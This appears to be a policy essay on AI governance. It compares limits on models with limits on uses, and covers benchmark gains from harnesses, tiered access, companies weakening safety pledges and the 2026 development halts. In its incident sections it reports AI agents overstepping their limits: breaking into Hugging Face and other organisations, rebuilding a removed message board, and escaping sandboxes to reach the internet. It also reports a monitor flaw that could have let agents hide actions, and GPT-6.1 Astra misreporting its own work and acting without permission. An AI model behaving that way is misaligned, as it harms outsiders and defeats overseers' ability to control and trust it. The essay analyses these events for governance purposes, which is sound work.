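Inference gain comes from using more computing time when the model runs, so that it can reason for longer or make more attempts. Suppose a model finds a way into a computer once in every 100 attempts and can check whether each one worked. Its chance of getting in at least once is about 10 percent with ten attempts, 63 percent with 100 and 99 percent with 500. A tester who makes only ten attempts will probably see no successes. Hacking suits this approach because checking is quick, while somebody growing a virus can't run 500 experiments overnight. Extra computing time can also make up for a weaker model. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat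 the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

Systems gain comes from tools, better instructions and the software that runs the model, known as a harness or scaffold. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw. People outside the company that built a model can find these gains too. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, reports results for Locus, a harness from the company Intology, on a test of how well AI can improve another model through further training. Claude Opus 5 scored 34.1 percent without a special harness and 44.7 percent with Locus, while Claude Fable 5 scored 41.8 percent. If Opus 5 had been tested only without Locus, a trigger at 40 percent would have stopped Fable 5 and cleared Opus 5, even though Opus 5 scored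 higher than Fable 5 when it used Locus.

Asset gain comes from something the testers don't have, such as classified data on software flaws or unpublished research on pathogens. Only a few organisations, mostly governments, hold these assets. Outsiders can't easily estimate the effect, but Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining computing power would.

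All three can push a model past a threshold it stayed below in the developer's tests. Inference and systems gains are also cheap compared with training a new model, and once somebody publishes a good scaffold, anyone can copy it. Future models may keep learning while in use, in which case the model customers have after a month will differ somewhat from the one that passed the tests.

Most of the paper's authors work at Google DeepMind, which could benefit from rules that shift some responsibility to the companies building on its models. But they don't propose dropping model tests. They acknowledge the objection that the underlying model limits what any scaffold can do, and that many of the most impressive systems use models at or near the frontier. They answer that improvements outside the model let more people reach a dangerous level of ability, even if the highest level stays the same.

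### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a best score of 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another, on the same day.

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long sessions, using features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize tried both at several levels of reasoning effort:

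| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---:|---:|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At every level of effort, the choice of harness would have determined whether a hard stop at 80 percent was triggered. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

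OpenAI had noticed the effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent after the company turned on the same kinds of features. Without them, Sol did not keep its reasoning from one move to the next, so it had to work out the game again each time.

These games don't measure danger, and the features were already part of ChatGPT and Codex. A tester who used the model as customers do would have found this gain before release. Locus is better evidence of gains that a developer might miss, because another company built it. The underlying model also mattered a great deal. On the Standard harness, Sol had scored only 7.8 percent, so the newer model added 55 points and the better harness another 37. (The harness had less room to help, since nothing can score above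 100.)

A safety margin could allow for such gains. Locus raised Opus 5's score by 31 percent, so a trigger set at three-quarters of the danger level would have covered it. Sol's score almost tripled, which would have required a trigger at about a third of that level. Benchmark percentages are a poor measure of ability, but the difference between these gains shows how hard it is to choose a margin. A margin wide enough to cover large gains would also halt models that no harness would make dangerous, while a narrow one would miss those gains.

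Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers test what a person with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. They also recommend retesting released models whenever somebody finds a better technique. A stop based on repeated tests could take effect after release, but only if the developer could still withdraw the model.

### One model under two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. In its announcement, quoted in Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the company described them as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". Anyone can use Fable. Mythos has looser safeguards for approved work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and at launch Anthropic offered it only to certain American organisations, as eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports.

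Both products would get the same result on a test of the underlying model's abilities. If that result halted release, security teams would lose a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. If the model passed, no one could tell from the test which customers needed stronger filters. Tiered access deals with both problems by giving vetted users more of the model's ability than the public gets.

According to TechSpot, when a request about hacking, biology or chemistry set off a filter in the previous version, Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that it had tuned the filters conservatively. They sometimes caught harmless requests, but took effect in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average.

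Controls on use can be wrong much more often than a hard stop and still be acceptable, because each mistake is small and easy to correct. Suppose that 100 sessions in a million are malicious, and that filters flag 50,000 sessions, including all the malicious ones. About 99.8 percent of the flags are false alarms. Nobody would accept that error rate in a rule that halted whole models, but when a filter raises a false alarm, a user gets a weaker answer, and Anthropic can adjust the filter the following week.

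Filters still can't see what is in the phisher's attachment. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer to look for misuse afterwards, when an analyst can examine hundreds of requests from one account and sometimes the attack itself. Long-running agents make misuse harder to detect. In July 2026 OpenAI wrote, in a passage quoted by the online commenter Jemal Young, that "monitoring individual actions no longer suffices" to follow what such a model is trying to do over days or weeks. Goemans and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could also check their customers' identities or look for unusual bursts of computing. But they doubt that misuse would always stand out, and privacy law may restrict these checks.

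Tiered access also gives the developer and its government power over who can defend themselves. *The Making of a Mythos*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, warned after the first Mythos release that restricted access put some countries at a disadvantage, and urged India to update or replace old systems in its critical infrastructure. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that governments may spend their money and attention on controlling models and neglect the weak software that makes attacks possible.

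### The European Union's two tracks

The EU's AI Act has separate duties for uses and for models. The duties for uses mainly cover those that the law considers high-risk, such as screening job or loan applicants. A company that builds a hiring tool has to manage its risks, keep records and design it so that people can oversee it. These duties apply whether the tool runs on a frontier model or a much simpler one. A company that uses the same frontier model to recommend restaurants has far fewer obligations.

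The other track applies to developers of general-purpose models, whatever their customers build. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The law presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can restrict a model.

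With two tracks, regulators can set different rules for a hiring tool and a restaurant guide while still taking the underlying model into account. But rules by use work best on organisations that regulators can find. An employer can keep records and face a fine, while a criminal who builds a hacking scaffold won't register it. The computing threshold, in turn, doesn't count anything a model gains in use. The EU's code of practice partly makes up for this by requiring developers to monitor their models after release, as Goemans and colleagues note.

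Few governments are ready to supervise how people deploy AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a mainly Chinese group, examined public information on 24 countries. Fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling deployment, including limits on AI systems' permissions.

### Preparing before a capability spreads

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call efforts to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands "brittle" because they depend on a single chokepoint. If somebody finds a much cheaper way to train models, the barrier stops working against everyone at once, and a society that relied on it will have few other defences. Nuclear controls could at least rely on enriched uranium being hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent for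 AI, although supporters of a hardwired pause would point to advanced chips.

They would put more effort into resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For hacking, this means paying people who report flaws and using AI to test hospitals, schools and power grids that can't afford good security. For biology, companies that make DNA would screen their orders more carefully, and trusted experts would look for gaps in the controls by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. These measures also help against attackers who don't use AI.

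Kapoor and Narayanan's precedent is software that automatically searches for security flaws. It has outperformed people for years and is free for anyone to use, including attackers. Defenders adopted it too, and had the advantage of better access to their own systems. They don't claim that such changes are painless. When attacks first spread across the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

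Resilience takes time, which restrictions can provide. Suppose hospitals need 18 months to repair their systems, and tiered access keeps a new hacking ability from spreading for 6 months. If the hospitals start when the developer announces the ability, they will be exposed for a year. A halt by every developer for another 6 months would cut this in half if the hospitals kept making repairs, but would otherwise only postpone the problem. Starting the repairs a year earlier would prevent the exposure even without a halt.

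Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run. They also admit that governments have done little to build resilience, because it needs money, new laws and cooperation between many agencies. The American government is not known for doing this well. A regulator may therefore be choosing between a hard stop, which is crude but which it could impose, and resilience, which is better but which it has repeatedly failed to build.

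### Harm with no customer involved

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026).

The attack came out of a test, so tiered access, filters on customers' requests, a list of high-risk uses and a hard stop on release would have been irrelevant. OpenAI paused some of its work afterwards, and its later staged reviews cover internal use.

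Someone who thinks safety depends on use could reply that the setting caused the harm, since the same agents could not have reached Hugging Face from a properly sealed environment. That is a fair point, but it means "use" has to include what a developer does with its own models.

The models' own tendencies also mattered. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it had permission to do. Sol, without the safeguards in OpenAI's products, attacked something outside the authorised target in 48 percent of cases, and Astra in none. Since the task was the same, the difference must come largely from the models. Astra's result may not hold in other settings, though, since the model sometimes attacked outside projects in AISI's simulated challenge.

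Three months before the incident, *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) urged policymakers to consider the risk of losing control of Mythos as well as the risk of misuse. Vetting customers offers little protection against a model that ignores its operator's limits.

### Weights outside the developer's control

Tiered access also fails if somebody steals the weights. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so a thief could run it without the public version's filters. The developer couldn't cut off the thief's access or see what the model was doing.

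Developers of open-weight models give up this control deliberately. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimated lag depends partly on the method, since the gap on Epoch's capabilities index was 8 points, closer to seven months of progress at the usual rate.

The gap in hacking seems slightly longer. In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well on narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer simulated attacks, it was closer to Opus 4.5, released the previous November. That put it four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. The American government's testing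 centre, CAISI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

One company's access controls can therefore keep an ability scarce for roughly a few months. Anyone with an open model could shorten that time by adding computing power, tools or further training. A hard stop on American companies wouldn't solve this either, since it wouldn't bind Z.ai.

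Open weights can help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a hospital can't change its methods in a week as a criminal gang can. The article also says that the White House's voluntary reviews for hacking risk reportedly leave out open models, the ones for which a review before release matters most.

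### Which limit suits which risk

Limits on use work only if someone can still control access when the harm occurs, there is enough context to tell harmful uses from harmless ones, and mistakes can be repaired. If any of these conditions fails, the limit has to apply earlier, to the model.

| Risk | Better place for the main limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and disinformation | Use: email scanning, account monitoring | The same text can be honest or harmful |
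| Unfair decisions about jobs or loans | Use: duties on the companies that build and use the tools | The harm depends on the decision, and regulators can find the company |
| Hacking with a hosted model | Use: vetted access and filters, with repairs to weak systems | Defenders need the same ability, and the developer can withdraw access |
| Hacking with open weights | Model: tests before anyone publishes the weights | Nobody can recall the copies |
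| Weapons capable of mass death | Both: a limit on the model and screening of DNA orders | Filters can fail, and recovery may be impossible |
| Agents escaping control during development | Model: limits on training and internal use, with strong isolation | The harm can come before release |

The World Internet Conference report divides the work in a similar way. It recommends quick responses to harms that are frequent and spread fast. For harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing before deployment, setting capability thresholds in advance and having a way to shut the system down.

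Hacking is the most difficult case because it moves from one row of the table to another. While only a hosted model has a given hacking ability, its developer can give defenders access first and cut off anyone who abuses it. Once an equally capable open model appears, those controls no longer matter. The case for a hard stop is therefore strongest at the release of weights, which is a single step that inspectors can easily see and nobody can reverse. The trigger for that stop would have to account for the tools and computing time that outside users will add later.

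## Does judgement hold under pressure where a rule would?

Whoever sets the trigger for a hard stop must choose how much to decide in advance and how much to leave to the people in charge at the time, who may be watching a rival pull ahead. Lawyers face the same choice in areas from traffic to pollution. Their work helps distinguish how much a decision-maker knows from how much they stand to lose.

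### Rules, standards and interested judges

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. A court decides the content of a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, after the act, when it knows the facts. A hard stop is a rule in this sense, and a safety case is closer to a standard.

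Rules take more work to write, since lawmakers have to study situations that may never arise. Standards take more work to use, since every driver has to guess what a court would say and every court has to investigate afresh. Kaplow therefore thought the choice depended mainly on how often the same situation comes up. If it is common, a rule saves work because lawmakers do the thinking once. If cases are rare and differ from one another, a standard takes less work. He also warned against assuming that rules must be crude, since a rule can be as detailed as a standard if lawmakers work out the detail in advance.

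A standard is better suited to deciding whether a new ability is too dangerous to release, because few models raise that question and no two raise it in the same way. Unauthorised access by agents, however, is now a familiar problem. By October 2026, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rule that halts a job whenever an agent reaches the internet without permission would apply often and require little judgement.

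In his comparison, Kaplow assumes that the court has no stake in the case, but a developer judging its own model has a large one. Suppose society loses 1 unit if a model is halted and 1,000 if there is a catastrophe, so a halt is worthwhile above a 0.1 percent risk. The developer loses 3 units from a halt, because its customers go elsewhere, and only 100 from a catastrophe, a tenth of society's loss. If it considers only its own interests, it will halt only above a 3 percent risk. A rule that halted models above a 1 percent risk would set the threshold ten times too high, but it would still do better than this developer, even if the developer knew the risk exactly.

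People who run AI companies also want to avoid catastrophe for its own sake, so the real bias is probably smaller. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere about the dangers, but concludes that he is not worried enough to delay the public share sale Anthropic is preparing. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, cite an estimate that Anthropic signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August. Many of these commit it for years, which makes a long halt harder to afford.

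A rule gets around this bias only if the interested party can't rewrite it.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic wrote, interpreted and revised its own rule. Over two and a half years, the conditions for a halt changed like this:

| Version | When Anthropic promised to halt | When it could go ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | Whenever its models advanced faster than it could meet the safety requirements for their level | In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless scaling |
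| 2 (from 2024) | Whenever the required safeguards were missing | If a rival passed, or was about to pass, the same threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 (2026) | If it can't show that catastrophic risk is contained, and it either has a significant lead or all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures | In other situations, at its own discretion |

To use the second version's exception, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own models, and work hard to persuade the American government to regulate. It justified the exception by saying that it would add little to the risk, since somebody else would already have created most of it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi sees a large difference between that clause and version 3.0, which lets Anthropic reach a dangerous threshold before anyone else.

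Critics say that Anthropic broke a promise that people had relied on. Their best evidence is what its staff used to say. When somebody complained that the original policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect the model weights from state-backed hackers. He thinks these assurances helped Anthropic win acceptance from people who would otherwise have objected to its work.

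Hubinger says in his defence that he was describing where the lines were, without claiming they would never move. The policy had always said Anthropic could revise it. Karnofsky, who thinks the specific commitments were the mistake, presents the change as a natural development of such a policy. He was not at the company when it made the original promises. Habryka says Karnofsky, unlike many of his colleagues, had earlier described those promises as a weaker sort of commitment.

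The two sides disagree less about pausing than it seems. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wants the company to face consequences for having made the promise. thezvi agrees, and gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had a model that would have triggered a halt. Habryka set up a betting market on whether the policy would ever force a pause, and its price has fallen to about zero.

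Karnofsky also says he has written down the circumstances in which he would favour Anthropic pausing by itself. That may well help him resist pressure later, but outsiders can't hold a company to a document they haven't seen.

### When a rival goes first

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its own requirements if it confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

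These conditions make the clause much stricter than a general permission to follow competitors. OpenAI must publicly admit what it is doing and can't become the least careful company. But OpenAI decides whether it has met the conditions, and under the clause its standards depend on those of a company it doesn't control.

GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* explains the reasoning behind such clauses. Developers increasingly measure a model's marginal risk against a baseline. GovAI considers this sensible in general, but risk can build up when the baseline includes competitors' latest models. Suppose every developer may release a model that adds up to 10 percent to the existing risk. Each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next, so after ten releases the risk could be 2.6 times as high even though every company has kept within its limit.

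A rule could prevent this by fixing the baseline at a particular date. OpenAI already does so for one of its biological thresholds, which METR quotes. The threshold compares the help a model gives with the help available from tools in 2021. Under a fixed baseline, a company can't excuse its model by pointing to one that a rival released last month.

### From Critical to release in two days

On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first time a model had reached the company's highest risk level. Two days later, OpenAI began rolling it out to selected organisations, with wider access to follow. The public version refused advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers could use the model's full abilities.

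OpenAI had been preparing since at least 7 August, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating. The rating came 25 days later, so OpenAI had longer to prepare for a halt than the two days suggest.

The framework does not forbid the release of a Critical model. According to the text METR quotes, such a model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and development halts only until OpenAI has specified those safeguards. So the release was compatible with the framework if the safeguards were in place and good enough, and OpenAI's leaders decide whether they were.

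OpenAI also chose when to announce the rating. A company that can finish its safeguards before declaring a model Critical can make the delay after the declaration as short as it likes. If the framework had required a 60-day wait after a Critical rating, OpenAI could not have released Astra before 31 October. It would have had a reason to declare the rating earlier, on 7 August, or to avoid declaring it at all.

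*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by modelrepublic, describes an earlier dispute over how to read OpenAI's framework. A complaint alleged that OpenAI had released a model without safeguards against misalignment that the framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were meant to apply only to models that could also act independently over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the wording was clear. No independent body could settle the question before the model was released.

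### Did nine of twelve companies move their thresholds?

Anthropic's change has encouraged the broader claim that nine of the twelve leading AI companies set thresholds for caution and then moved them under competitive pressure. The claim appears in a picture caption in The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*.

The published record doesn't support the claim that nine companies have moved their capability thresholds. METR found that nine of the twelve companies' policies contained such thresholds in December 2025, but it was not counting changes to them. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of the twelve policies that he could find, and only seven companies had published more than one labelled version. He also found nine files that companies had replaced without changing the label, but only two of the replacements altered a commitment.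 The total could reach nine only if all seven companies had moved their thresholds and the two replacements had moved thresholds at two other companies.

Zhu's paper also contains the figure nine out of twelve. In nine of the twelve revisions he traced in detail, most changes to existing commitments weakened them. Someone may have confused revisions with companies, or METR's count of thresholds with a count of changes.

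The true picture is still unflattering. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) names four companies that had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause by themselves near a danger line: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the same four. Zhu's figures show what happened in the largest revision that he traced at each of the seven companies:

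| Company and revision | Commitments weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

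These numbers cover commitments of every kind, including security and governance, and a weaker promise doesn't always mean a more dangerous company. But some of the changes concern triggers. Google DeepMind once set a research threshold at a substantial acceleration over 2020–2024 rates, with a doubling as its example. The new version compares progress with unspecified "historical rates", although the company announced that it had sharpened its thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found a similar loosening at xAI. In February 2025 the company committed to having outside experts test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it might let them see unredacted documents.

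Companies are also less open about weakening their commitments than about strengthening them. By Zhu's strict measure, their own accounts did not identify 70 percent of the weakened commitments, compared with 52 percent of the strengthened ones. The exact percentages are uncertain because he used AI models for most of the classification and settled the disputed cases himself, without an independent check by a second person. The gap was in the same direction when he tried two other models.

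For someone choosing between rules and judgement, quiet rule changes matter more than the number of companies, because a rule's great advantage is that people can see when a company breaks it. If the company can quietly change the rule first, nobody sees a breach. Zhu proposes a legal duty to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Anthropic already marks up the full text for most of its revisions, but not for the change to version 3.0.

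### The halts of 2026

No company's fixed capability threshold is known to have stopped a frontier model outright in 2026, but companies halted work several times when their leaders thought it necessary. The table gives the main cases.

| Date | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | The attack on Hugging Face, and early signs that Astra might be Critical | OpenAI's reinforcement learning for models close to release; its largest planned run also waited | Two weeks; the largest run resumed on 28 August | OpenAI |
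| Summer | Followed the discovery that Claude models had broken into outside organisations during tests | Anthropic's external hacking tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Anthropic |
| 20 September | A research model used a configuration error to reach the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of OpenAI's frontier models | 11 days | OpenAI |
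| 28 September | Poor results in internal tests of honesty and of keeping to permitted tasks | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanent for that version | OpenAI |
| November | A precaution, with no incident behind it | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model, moved to January | At least six weeks | Anthropic |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the two reasons for the August pause. On 31 August, Anthropic described its summer halts in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of its own tests after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and found three break-ins, a count that later rose to four.

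OpenAI's August pause and Anthropic's summer halts therefore came after harm to outsiders. The September pause followed an escape that OpenAI says it contained. Only the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's pretraining delay came before any reported incident with the model concerned. Anthropic also postponed some launches to improve its detection of misuse, and held back one advanced model from full internal use, according to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*.

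A list of halts leaves out the times when somebody should have stopped and didn't. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised internet traffic in May, two months before an audit revealed how serious it was. When the company removed the agents' message board and restarted its tests, the agents built another within days. Rosenbacke and colleagues take both details from a United Nations scientific panel. Judgement failed here because people didn't understand what they were seeing, and commercial pressure may have had little to do with it. A simple rule against unexplained internet access could have stopped the work in May.

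### How the September pause ended

OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to the company, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced the resumption only on 23 October. Training now runs without internet access.

OpenAI used part of the pause to let teams of AI agents attack its own defences. The agents found unknown flaws in the software, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. They escaped from their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it repaired the weaknesses before resuming, and that the agents found no easy way to escape while hiding their activity from its monitors.

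METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed everything affecting its working safeguards, but they said on 22 October that they had not verified this, The Straits Times reports. OpenAI had itself set the condition for resuming, decided that it had met it, and restarted three weeks before telling the public.

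OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the pause, according to Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026) reports that Google announced the model, with restricted access at first, on the day before the pause ended. Because OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, its rivals then had no new OpenAI flagship to compete against until GPT-6.2 came out in November.

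OpenAI did stop while others continued, which counts against the most pessimistic view, that no company will ever give up a week of progress. But the test was fairly mild. If the leading companies are three months apart, 11 days is about an eighth of that gap. OpenAI also had strong reasons of its own to repair a system that agents kept escaping from, with legislators and prosecutors paying attention.

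Business and safety interests favoured the same decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, telling the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor at telling users honestly what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking permission. Sam Altman called the decision part of the "normal course" of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Customers would probably have objected to it even if they had never heard of AI risk. A model that is honest, obedient and very profitable but might help someone make a virus would be a much harder test of judgement.

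Anthropic's delay is better evidence for judgement, since six weeks is about half of a three-month lead and no incident forced the decision. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and fixed over 18,000 security issues. It may extend the delay if the work isn't going well enough by January. However, Anthropic was ahead at the time, and it lost less than six weeks of progress because it continued its research on a smaller scale. Nobody has yet seen how either company behaves when a halt would mean losing the lead permanently.

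### Who else can order a stop

In all five cases in the table, the company stopped itself. Governments have some power to stop a company, but most of that power is new, untested or only proposed.

The European Commission has the clearest authority. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers mostly cover what companies offer in Europe. The Commission would find it much harder to reach a developer in California that used a dangerous model only in its own laboratory.

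In the United States, the government has had to rely on export controls, with which it temporarily shut down Claude Fable 5, as thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, notes. Two bills from the summer of 2026 would create more suitable powers:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, includes an emergency shutdown authority. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would enforce the law, and states would permanently lose the power to make their own rules on the subject. thezvi warned, before he had read the full bill, that if this official didn't want to act, nobody else could.
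- Representative Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require large companies to be able to cut off a model that they host. Fines would reach roughly $20 million a day, which thezvi thinks a big company would happily pay to keep its model running. The threat of a court order would matter more. The bill wouldn't apply to weights that people have already downloaded.

State laws rely mainly on disclosure. In California, a large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore weaken its own rule, explain why, and still comply with the law. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, but no official can halt a model because it seems too dangerous. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027.

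Courts are less predictable. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for an emergency order to stop OpenAI from developing ChatGPT until a third party had approved its safeguards. He used the companies' own statements that they could not slow down unless the government forced them to to argue his case. thezvi was unsure whether the case had merit. OpenAI replied that it was willing to work with states on industry-wide policies.

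The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September gives no one new power to stop anything. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) accurately describes the arrangement as self-policing.

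| Who could order a stop | What they could stop | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Availability of a model in the EU | In force since August |
| US government | Access to a model, through export controls | Used once, on Claude Fable 5 |
| Under Secretary of Commerce | Models in an emergency | Proposed in the FRONTIER Act |
| California and New York | Nothing directly; penalties for breaking the publication rules | California in force; New York from January 2027 |
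| Courts | Whatever a judge orders | Florida has asked for an order |
| Signatories of the White House accord | Only their own models | Voluntary |

### Rules for a supervisor

If companies have too much at stake to judge themselves and nobody can write a complete rule, somebody else could make the judgement, under rules of their own. In Rosenbacke and colleagues' proposal, a supervisor inside each frontier company would have employee-level access and the authority to halt any action on a short, published list. The list might include training runs above a certain amount of computing power, releases above a certain capability level, and letting agents operate outside a sandbox.

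Unlike an embedded evaluator, the supervisor could say no. All the companies would pay into a common fund managed by an independent body, so no company could punish its supervisor by withholding money. This matters because of Karpf's objection to evaluators. He expects outsiders who sit beside much better-paid employees to start applying for their jobs, and argues that bank supervision works only because governments require it.

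A supervisor with this much power could also make mistakes, so the paper lists rules that the arrangement would need:

- **Evidence:** the contract says in advance what evidence justifies a stop.
- **Duration:** it also says how long a stop lasts. The supervisor can impose a short emergency stop, but only the independent body can extend it.
- **Appeal:** the company can challenge a stop quickly.
- **Overrides:** anyone who overrules a stop has to give a name and a reason, which the supervisor publishes.
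- **Inaction:** the supervisor records decisions not to act, and somebody reviews them.
- **Independence:** supervisors serve fixed terms, declare their interests and wait before taking a job at the company.

The rule on inaction comes from banking. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Under these rules, OpenAI's engineers and supervisor would have had to write down in May why they thought the strange internet traffic could wait.

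The September pause shows how the other rules might work. The supervisor could have stopped training on 20 September, as soon as the agent reached the internet, without deciding how dangerous the model was. OpenAI could have appealed the same week. To resume on 1 October, it would have had to satisfy the independent body, which might have asked METR or Redwood to check the repairs first. This would probably have lengthened the pause. If OpenAI had gone ahead anyway, the public would have known who made the decision and why.

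Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that rules "relocate" discretion, because someone still has to decide what the trigger means and whether a company has reached it. Their evidence is also indirect. They collected fifty older mechanisms, from referees to stock-exchange circuit breakers, but none has been used on a technology that develops as fast as AI and might recognise when it is being inspected. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, which gives them a stake in the idea.

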